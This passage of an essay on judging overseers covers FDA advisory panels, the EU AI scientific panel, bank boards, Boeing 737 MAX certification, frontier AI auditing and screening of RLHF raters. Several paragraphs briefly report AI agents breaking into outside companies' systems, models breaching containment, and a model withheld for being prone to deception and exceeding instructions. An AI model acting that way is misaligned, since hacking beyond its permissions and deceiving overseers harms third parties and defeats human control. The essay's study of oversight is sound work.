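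The fall in meetings is clearer. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said of panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed." KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that he called them redundant and a great deal of work for the company and the agency. Days later he denied having said that the FDA would abandon them, and the health department called panels a critical tool, according to BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*. He resigned in November. Jefferies still found no new panels between August and the end of the year, and attributed this largely to a decision in September to phase them out for individual drugs. At least three companies say the FDA told them to prepare for a meeting and then changed its mind, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory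 meetings*.

The FDA still had more than 30 advisory committees in March 2026, on subjects such as opioids, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). Some FDA staff had long thought that certain meetings served as political cover, and the agency may lose little scientific advice by dropping those. But the meetings are public, and when the FDA decides without one, outsiders can't compare the experts' arguments as they could with Aduhelm.

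### The EU's scientific panel on AI

The European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts on 1 June 2026 to add to the knowledge of its AI Office, which had 140 staff according to Agence Europe. The panel advises the office and national authorities on matters such as how to evaluate a model and which models pose systemic risks.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission chooses members through an open call for renewable two-year terms. At least four fifths must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country in that group may have more than three members. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They also declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

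The panel has two formal powers:

- **Alerts.** If a majority of members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The office then has two weeks to process it. It can demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or ask for changes, or it can close the alert without doing anything.
- **Requests for information.** If a third of the members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The AI Office may refuse, but it must give reasons.

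Under the second power, only the member leading the task, called the rapporteur, and the task's contributors (normally two) may see the documents. If the panel then voted on an alert based on them, the other 57 members would have to rely on what three colleagues told them. A vote of 50 to 10 might reflect only three informed opinions, much as the seven votes at Coast IRB rested on one recommendation. The rules exist to protect trade secrets. The panel could reduce the problem by asking the three to write separate assessments before they confer.

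In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about such losses of control. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

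According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information. The office asked two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, and what they had changed as a result. Drawing on the panel's expertise is useful because a specialist may know which question a company would prefer not to answer. It is too early to judge the panel by results, since its members first met in person on 23 November and the Commission's accounts of its meetings mention no alerts.

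### Knowledge against independence

People learn how the leading AI developers work mainly by working for them or with them. The EU panel includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. The independence rule allows this because it applies only during a member's term. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo as one of four outside organisations whose assessors would work inside the company. The independence rule covers an expert's own contracts but doesn't mention contracts held by the expert's organisation. Members must still declare any interest that others could reasonably see as compromising.

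None of this shows that these members would be lenient. Former employees can be a company's harshest critics, and a panel without such people would probably ask worse questions. Suppose an insider recognises 70% of serious faults but keeps quiet about a third of those, and so reports 47%. An outsider recognises 40% and reports them all. The insider is slightly more useful, despite the bias. If the faults one misses are unrelated to the faults the other misses, the two together report 68%. A second insider would add less than the outsider does if both insiders keep quiet about the same things.

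That is an argument for mixing the two, but only if someone can find out who the insiders are. The FDA bars committee members from meetings that could affect their financial interests, and uses a disclosure form to check for conflicts. It can grant a waiver when it needs someone's expertise badly enough. In the title of its 2026 report, GAO calls for more openness about how the FDA makes these decisions. In the 2019 study of FDA panels, members' conflicts of interest were not associated with whether the agency followed the panel. Conflicts could still have affected the votes, since the agency could have followed biased and unbiased panels equally often.

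A panel can also have indirect financial ties to a company. The United Nations has a panel of 40 AI experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first brief was about the Hugging Face incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that stopping the agents in this case is no assurance that people can control more capable ones. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed the AI companies it was assessing. It isn't obvious how such ties would influence a panel's findings, because a donor with shares in a company might want mild ones, while a donor who funds research on AI risk might prefer alarming ones.

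The UN and EU panels also share a member, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel. Their agreement would therefore count for a little less than agreement between two unconnected groups.

### Bank directors, one by one and as a group

Panels advise, but a company's board can give orders. Yet in most industries nobody tests whether the board's outside directors know enough about the business, though banking is an exception.

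The European Central Bank assesses the experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time of each new director at the largest banks in the euro area. Under its guide, an outside director should normally have three years of recent, relevant experience at a high level, and a chair should have ten. A bank can still propose someone with less, but has to explain why that person is suitable, for example because colleagues have the missing knowledge and the candidate will take a course. Supervisors can interview candidates, and they sometimes sit in on board meetings.

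The ECB also considers whether the board as a whole knows enough. A board could have ten members who all understand mortgages and would each pass individually, but none who understands derivatives. The European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for supervisors, provides a template in which a bank rates every director's knowledge of each subject. The completed template shows which subjects no director understands. Subjects that only one director understands also deserve attention. If one director understands commercial property and recognises 70% of the bad loans in that field, the board will catch about 70%, however many colleagues vote with that director. A second, equally good director who judges independently would raise this to 91%.

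HBOS, a British bank that needed rescuing in 2008, had lent heavily to property companies and relied on short-term borrowing to do so. In 2015 an inquiry by two British regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, concluded that the bank's board lacked sufficient experience and knowledge of banking. A parliamentary commission had reached a similar conclusion in 2013, and called the board's governance a "triumph of process over purpose." The outside directors had had successful careers, but mostly in other industries, and the regulator at the time had approved everyone on the board.

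Banking experience alone would not have been enough, since Peter Cummings, who ran the division with the largest losses, was a career banker. The board needed someone who knew enough to challenge him and was willing to do it. The ECB's tests can establish knowledge more easily than willingness to challenge, and like other expertise audits, they don't measure how many bad loans a person would catch.

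### What the court said about Boeing's board

HBOS's directors may have received the figures but failed to understand them, whereas Boeing's directors, according to a Delaware court, had no regular way to receive the information.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model the FAA had certified as safe, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. Such cases are hard to win under Delaware law because shareholders must show that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings.

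In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claims to proceed on both grounds. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not discuss it regularly. Managers had no duty to report on it to the directors, and the reports they did make were occasional and mostly favourable. Before the first crash, some managers had seen warning signs that never reached the board. Zurn also held that the first crash was itself a warning, and that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the directors ignored it.

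The ruling decided whether the case could continue, so Zurn had to treat the shareholders' allegations as true. Many of them drew on Boeing's board papers. The directors settled two months later, and their insurers paid $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

The legal test is therefore about effort. A board that sets up a safety committee, meets every month and reads the reports in good faith will probably pass, even if none of its members would recognise a dangerous flight-control system. The court's questions about information and the ECB's questions about knowledge address different failures, so a safety board needs good answers to both.

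### Safety committees at AI developers

More is publicly known about OpenAI's safety committee than about any other AI developer's. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and oversees the whole company, including the business that sells ChatGPT.

Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. The Decoder listed the other members in 2024 as Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee that year. On a chart of expertise like the one banks use, Nakasone would fill the row for cybersecurity, but Kolter would have been alone in the row for machine learning research. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and later tested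 AI models for the US government, joined in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the board of the business.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, the new member, sees a meaningful risk that people will irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term, and doubts that the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk enough. This is some evidence that Christiano thinks independently. However, OpenAI chose its own overseers, and no equivalent of a banking supervisor had to approve the appointment.

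When OpenAI set up its safety committee in its present form, senior managers were to brief it on the safety evaluations of major models. The company's staff produce those evaluations, so what the committee learns depends on how freely they can work and speak. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

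Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, then wrote to the committee in October. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* warns that the handling of their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three are in a dispute with the company, but if they are right, warnings could stop before they reach the committee, as they did at Boeing. The outside assessors whom OpenAI announced in November could give the committee another source of information. They will examine the models' alignment, their safeguards and the systems that monitor them, and would help the committee most if they could report to it without going through managers.

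The committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with a risk. Kolter confirmed this power in an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), but would not say whether the committee had ever used it, because its proceedings are confidential. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

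The cancellation shows that someone at OpenAI can stop a model. It is weaker evidence about the committee, because the public explanation came from an executive. A committee that never intervenes may be overseeing a careful company, or it may be approving everything. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which is true, without revealing technical secrets, by publishing how many releases the committee has reviewed, questioned and delayed.

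In 2023 Anthropic gave the power to choose some, and eventually most, of its directors to a separate trust whose trustees own no shares in the company. This makes it harder for managers to pick their own overseers, but the trustees then face the novice's problem of judging expertise they may not have. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, internal councils approve the company's response to dangerous capabilities. Insiders are likely to understand the models, but they are less independent of the people who want to release them.

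The EU has started to set expectations for such bodies. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to say who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. Developers must also give these people enough money, staff, computing power and access to information. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these commitments using practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a checklist. The code would have addressed Boeing's problem, since it requires someone to be responsible and informed. It does less about HBOS's problem because the developer still chooses the people.

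### A checklist for panels and boards

An outsider can ask these questions about a panel or board without understanding the work it oversees:

1. **Who chose the members, and who can remove them?** Be wary if the answer to both is the people they oversee.
2. **Which member understands each major risk?** For each risk, there should be at least two who could question a specialist, and they should not have learned the subject in the same place.
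3. **What do members see that managers did not select?** They might have staff of their own, outside assessors or a private channel for employees' warnings.
4. **How many members studied the evidence themselves?** Count those opinions, and give less weight to the votes of members who relied on a colleague's summary.
5. **When do members record their opinions?** If they write them down before the discussion, it is possible to see later who merely followed the chair.
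6. **Who pays the members, their employers and their research?** An interest doesn't have to exclude someone, but the other members should not all share it.
7. **What has the body rejected, delayed or changed?** A long list of approvals is hard to interpret unless some of the proposals were known to be bad.
8. **How often was it right when the truth came out later?** If that has happened too rarely to count, give the body an old case whose hidden fault is now known, and see whether it finds the fault.

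## Delegating the checking to those who know more

An overseer that lacks expertise can take a panel's advice or delegate part of the checking. The people best able to do that checking often work for the company that made the product. Most of the world's aviation authorities let them do it, and flying has become extremely safe. The FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way, before the crashes of 2018 and 2019.

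### How the FAA delegates

American law lets the FAA authorise qualified private people to make some of its decisions. Since 2009 it has done this largely by giving powers to whole companies, which set up units of their own employees to act for the agency. Boeing pays these authorised representatives, but in this role they are supposed to serve the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes the system at length. For a new aircraft it works roughly like this:

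1. The FAA and the manufacturer agree which rules the aircraft has to meet.
2. The manufacturer writes certification plans for the aircraft's various systems, listing the documents and tests that will show compliance.
3. The FAA decides which plans and documents to approve itself and which to leave to the company's representatives.
4. The representatives check their colleagues' work and decide whether it meets the rules.
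5. The FAA reviews some of those decisions, choosing them by risk, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied.

In the third step, the FAA is meant to keep whatever is new or critical to safety and delegate what engineers already understand well. Most of the work is already well understood. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

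After the crashes, the FAA commissioned a review by experts from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's unit of representatives had about 1,500. According to the House committee's report, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans (32%) in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft. The international review puts the initial share at about 40%.

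The international review did not consider delegation on this scale unsafe, provided the regulator stays sufficiently involved. It criticized the FAA for having "inadequate awareness" of one piece of software and so being unable to independently judge the work Boeing proposed to do on it.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can lead to a stall. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots could no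 longer recover.

When the FAA first heard about MCAS, the system worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Hours after senior managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

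Some people at Boeing had already seen signs of danger. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". In 2015 one of the authorised representatives asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. The following year, Boeing staff discussed what would happen if it activated repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of this reached the FAA. No rule specifically required Boeing or its representatives to pass it on.

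The FAA did hear about MCAS, but in terms that made it seem less important than it was. According to minutes from 2013, Boeing employees worried that stressing that MCAS was new might bring "greater certification and training impact." They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s already had. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

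Boeing denies that it hid anything. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it new. The committee accepts that the FAA received such information, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis and detail. The international review supports the committee on that point. It found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments, and that the agency's engineers could not have learned from the certification documents which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing had not updated some of those documents after the redesign. It also sent only a summary of its hazard analysis, too late for the FAA to influence the design.

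The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash.

The FAA originally chose well which approvals to keep. It planned to approve two safety assessments covering MCAS, but delegated one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other, which still needed corrections, in January 2017. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed, with hindsight, that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, and the assessments did contain something to question. Boeing had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in ten million. To reach that figure, it multiplied the chance of a system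 failure by one in a thousand, to account for the chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions. This allowed the system itself to fail as often as one time in ten thousand. The reviewers objected, as an experienced FAA engineer might have, that the factor came from guidance on choosing test flights and that using it this way was not standard practice.

### Formal and real authority

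In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A boss who knows little about the options will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority even though the boss keeps the right to decide.

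Suppose a regulator learns enough to judge an item for itself with probability E, and the company's checkers learn enough with probability e. When only the company is informed, the regulator accepts its proposal, which is also the best one for the public with probability α. When neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. In a simplified version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the chance of a good outcome is then

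E + (1 − E)eα.

If E is 0.2 and both e and α are 0.9, this is about 85%. If the company has more to lose from a safe decision and α falls to 0.5, the result drops to 56%. Raising E by ten percentage points adds 1.9 points in the first case and 5.5 in the second. The regulator should therefore spend its limited time where the company's interests differ most from the public's, even if other items are technically harder.

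More supervision isn't always better in this model. The subordinate's reward for studying a problem is proportional to 1 − E, because the effort is wasted whenever the boss makes the decision alone. A boss who interferes less can get more initiative from subordinates, which is one of the theory's main arguments for delegation.

Much of this fits the MAX. The FAA had formal authority over every part of the aircraft, but Boeing had real authority over MCAS. Boeing also had a strong reason to prefer a particular answer, because it wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure".

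But the case differs from the model in at least two ways. In the model, E depends only on the boss's own effort, whereas how much the FAA learned also depended on what Boeing chose to emphasise. The boss in the model also knows when they are uninformed, while the FAA thought it had a reasonable picture of MCAS. An overseer with a false picture has no reason to ask for help or refuse to decide, as it could if it knew it was ignorant.

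Knowledge was also uneven within Boeing. According to the House committee, the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly, though others in the company knew both. Delegating to the party that knows more helps only if the knowledge reaches the person who makes the finding and that person is willing to use it.

### Knowing where to look

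The FAA could delegate most of its findings, but to be safe it had to choose for itself which ones to keep. If one of the 91 certification plans had contained a serious fault and the FAA had kept 12 plans at random, it would have had a 13% chance of keeping the faulty one. To do better, it needed to know which systems were new, which could cause a crash, and where Boeing's assumptions were doubtful.

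Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant. Boeing did not single out MCAS, so the FAA did not concentrate on it. Relying on the company in this way can be worse than choosing which changes to check at random, because the company has least reason to draw attention to the changes it would rather not discuss.

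Hazard ratings create a similar problem. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, partly because it made the doubtful assumption that pilots would respond quickly if the system failed. A safety-critical classification would have brought more scrutiny from the FAA, including scrutiny of how quickly pilots respond.

The international review noted that other aviation authorities publish criteria for what companies must show them, typically how critical an item is, how new it is and what past experience suggests. Its members made several recommendations that would have helped with MCAS:

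- Companies should describe every change in what a system does as early as possible, whatever its provisional hazard rating.
- The FAA should examine every major hazard that depends mainly on the crew's response, in case it is potentially catastrophic.
- The FAA should refuse descriptions of a system that are scattered across several documents.
- Representatives should be able to talk directly to FAA engineers without fear of reprisal. Boeing's procedures required them to try to resolve most problems internally first.

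To oversee delegated checks, FAA engineers have to know enough to ask what happens when a sensor is wrong, and to notice that a system has changed since they last looked at it. GAO's finding that the FAA didn't know how many of its staff had the skills it needed is therefore especially worrying.

A regulator can also test its choices by re-examining a random sample of delegated findings. If 5% of the findings are seriously flawed, a sample of 20 will include at least one flawed finding 64% of the time. The regulator still needs someone who can recognise the flaw, and managers who will act on it. In two other cases, involving a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787, the House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

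### The redesign and Boeing's powers now

Before the MAX could fly passengers again, the FAA had a Technical Advisory Board review the new version of MCAS. The board's experts came from the FAA, NASA, the US Air Force and a government transport research centre, and none had worked on the original certification. The redesigned software compares readings from both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly after a single event. HSToday reports that the FAA also kept responsibility for the compliance findings on the design changes instead of delegating them.

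The board had an easier task than the original reviewers because, after two crashes, everyone knew where to look. Its work is good evidence about the new MCAS but weaker evidence that a similar board would have found the fault in the old one. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, even in the FAA's second review, Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The earlier assumption about that reaction time had proved wrong.

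Boeing still has delegated powers. AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* reports that the FAA renewed them for three years from June 2025. Boeing took longer to fully regain the power to issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA had limited or suspended this power in 2019 for the MAX, and in 2022 for the 787 because of production problems. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) restored the power for all new MAX and 787 aircraft in July.

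The alternate weeks let the FAA compare two groups of checkers on similar aircraft without knowing the correct verdict on each one. According to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, the results were comparable. If Boeing's staff had been much laxer, they would probably have found fewer faults. However, both groups could have missed the same faults, and Boeing had good reason to be careful while the FAA was watching. Because the certificates concern whether an aircraft has been built properly to an approved design, the comparison can't show whether Boeing's representatives would now speak up about a dangerous design.

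In a 2021 report, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that its representatives were independent enough. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the report's recommendations, and two remain open. One of those two is to update the rule for changed versions of existing aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology.

### The complaint that the FAA delegates too little

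Three of the seven manufacturers that GAO interviewed in its study of electric aircraft had the opposite complaint, a lack of delegation. FAA staff have to oversee even routine certification work, so companies must plan that work around when staff are available. Two manufacturers said this could slow certification.

The FAA wants settled policies for the technology and more experience with it before delegating this work. Its rules also prevent delegates from setting special conditions, granting exemptions or approving departures from policy, and electric projects currently need many such decisions.

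Manufacturers naturally want faster reviews, and GAO did not choose its seven manufacturers to be representative. But delays do matter, and an FAA specialist who spends a day on a routine inspection has less time for a novel battery. The agency might be able to delegate routine inspections sooner than judgements about new designs. Still, its general approach seems right after the 737 MAX. By doing the first projects themselves, FAA engineers learn what can go wrong, and so which parts of later projects they can leave to others. Officials told GAO that the first few applications had taken a lot of resources and that they expected the process to become easier.

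### Who could check frontier AI developers

Governments face a similar choice with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Developers know far more about their models than most outsiders do, and much of what they know is confidential. Delegates in aviation can apply detailed rules developed over decades, while standards for assessing frontier AI are still being developed. The table gives four options and some ways to find out whether the checkers are competent.

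| Who checks the developer | Who could check the checker | How |
|---|---|---|
| Private auditors | An accreditation body and a public "auditor of auditors" | Qualifications, observed audits, re-examination of finished audits |
| Government evaluators | National auditors and evaluators in other countries | Skills audits, separate tests of the same model |
| A body funded by the industry | A government regulator | The regulator's own inspections of some developers |
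| Standing government supervisors | National auditors and inspectors general | Skills audits, investigations after failures |

**Private auditors.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and requires them to take less on trust. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

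The levels show how much an audit result depends on the developer's honesty. An auditor at the first level could easily receive an accurate but misleading description, as the FAA did with MCAS. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected. They also recommend that a finding expire automatically when its assumptions stop being true. Such a rule would have mattered in March 2016, when Boeing made MCAS stronger but some of the documents stayed the same.

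To check the auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. They also propose a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Such a body can also re-examine finished audits. In its 2023 inspections, the accounting board found significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but accreditation doesn't guarantee good work even in a long-established profession.

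Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could benefit if audits became common. The paper acknowledges the main conflict of interest, which is that the client normally pays the auditor. It calls for rules that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for research into other ways of paying auditors.

Those rules may soon matter in Illinois. In July 2026 the state enacted SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The requirement guarantees auditing firms a market, which gives them a reason to hire and train specialists. It also gives developers a reason to look for an undemanding firm, much as the sponsor of a medical trial can look for an undemanding ethics board.

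The standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, already sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. These organisations must define what their auditors need to know and assess whether each auditor knows it. National accreditation bodies can then check the certifiers, partly by watching them conduct audits. These checks are sensible, but they cover skill in auditing management systems. An auditor may be very good at finding out whether a company follows its procedure for testing models and still be unable to tell whether the tests are any good.

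Planted faults would measure that second skill more directly. A developer or government laboratory could train a model with a hidden fault, give it to several auditing firms and publish how many found it. The result would apply only to kinds of fault that someone knows how to plant, but a firm that missed most planted faults would still have difficulty justifying its accreditation.

**Government evaluators.** Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ their own specialists to test models. They don't need a developer's fees, which removes one reason to be lenient. But they began under voluntary agreements, and an evaluator that depends on a developer's cooperation may hesitate to offend it.

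National auditors can examine such an institute's staffing, but they would struggle to judge its tests. Institutes in different countries are better able to check each other. If two of them tested the same model separately and only one found a dangerous capability, the other could investigate why it missed it. Joint testing is better for sharing knowledge but worse for checking, because the teams no longer reach their results independently. Teams that have learned the same methods may also miss the same things.

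American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They fund it jointly, and its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect every plant. The inspectors know the work well, and no single operator can choose a more lenient body. Operators also have a strong interest in each other's safety, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

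That last incentive may be weaker in AI, where a developer might gain customers from a rival's failure. Staff on loan from competitors would also see valuable secrets. Joint funding stops one company from choosing its own auditor, but the companies together could still keep the body's budget small or its standards low. In the nuclear industry, a government regulator does its own inspections and can notice what the institute overlooks. Without such a regulator, an AI body would mostly have to catch its own mistakes.

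**Standing government supervisors.** The legal scholar Peter Wills argues that governments should supervise frontier developers directly, as they do banks. Supervisors would have a continuing right to information from inside a company and would build expertise by using it. This addresses a weakness of the other options, in which people who come for a few weeks each year may never learn what normal work at the company looks like. The United States does something similar with nuclear power, where resident inspectors work on site at every plant.

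Access alone isn't enough. The FAA had an office devoted to overseeing Boeing, but it had only about two technical staff for each Boeing programme, and some of them were new. Bank supervisors had extensive access to Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not fully appreciated its weaknesses or acted forcefully enough on those they did find. Supervisors may also come to see things as the company does, which is one reason the nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors between plants. The government would also have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the developers, who can usually pay more.

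A government could combine these options by leaving most of the checking to private auditors and keeping a smaller team of supervisors. The supervisors would choose some models and claims to examine themselves and re-examine a random sample of the rest. They would need access to documents and staff that neither the developer nor the auditor had selected, and developers would have to report significant changes to a model after an audit. If the team could examine only 12 of 91 items itself, it should first choose those where a safe answer would most harm the developer's interests.

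## Checking the people who rate AI outputs

AI developers delegate judgement too. Their researchers can't read every output a model produces in training, so they pay raters to do it, often through outside companies. A developer that wants good raters usually does something like this:

1. Recruit candidates through a freelance platform or a contractor.
2. Give them an entry test and compare their answers with the researchers' own.
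3. Train those who pass, with written instructions that cover awkward cases.
4. Hide questions with known answers among their normal work, and have several people rate some of the same outputs.
5. Retrain or drop the raters who do badly.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that even after screening, raters may agree poorly with each other and with the researchers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some projects also use "super raters" to maintain the quality of the ratings.

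### How OpenAI chose 40 raters

OpenAI described its early screening process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs by quality, and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

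The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, and marked the written replies out of 7. They chose the final raters subjectively, with soft cut-offs of 75% agreement and 6 out of 7. The new raters then received training and detailed instructions, and researchers answered their questions in a chat room.

These tests mostly showed whether candidates judged outputs the same way the researchers did. That was reasonable for a team whose main task was to recognise helpful and harmful text. But none of the tests specifically measured whether a candidate could find a subtle error in, say, a medical answer, and the researchers might have missed such an error themselves.

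Screening also didn't lead to unusually high agreement. The raters OpenAI had screened agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a comparison group it had not screened, from the same suppliers, agreed 77.3% of the time. The unscreened raters may have had easier cases, or shared a simple preference such as liking longer answers, so their higher agreement doesn't mean they were better raters.

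The instructions affected the ratings as well. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when rating training data, and to do the reverse in the final evaluations. A competent rater following the training-data instructions could therefore have preferred a helpful answer that contained a mistake.

### The move to specialists

OpenAI was much more selective three years later. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, such as nursing and law. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Its researchers read the first tasks themselves. People whose work was consistently good became reviewers, and the best reviewers went on to find and train others.

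OpenAI then brought in more professionals to compare the models' work with that of human experts, without telling them which was which. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess, because the models had recognisable styles and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work.

Developers have generally published less about the raters whose verdicts train their products. Anthropic's 2025 model reports mention fair pay for these workers but give no results from entry tests. The industry has shown signs of moving towards specialists, though not consistently. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Less than a year earlier, however, Google's contractors had lost the right to skip questions outside their knowledge.

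A cheaper option is to have experts write the marking criteria and let other people apply them. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports a test of this with a co-author who had not taken part in the discussions with the communities concerned. The co-author's labels matched another annotator's 92% of the time for pallanguzhi, a South Indian board game, and 88% for a Braille notetaker, but only 64% for a guide cane, which blind people use to find obstacles. Without the experts' background knowledge, the co-author sometimes read a criterion differently from how its designer intended. One annotator and three objects are too few to show how common this is, but a developer could run the same comparison on its own criteria in an afternoon.

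### How often experts agree

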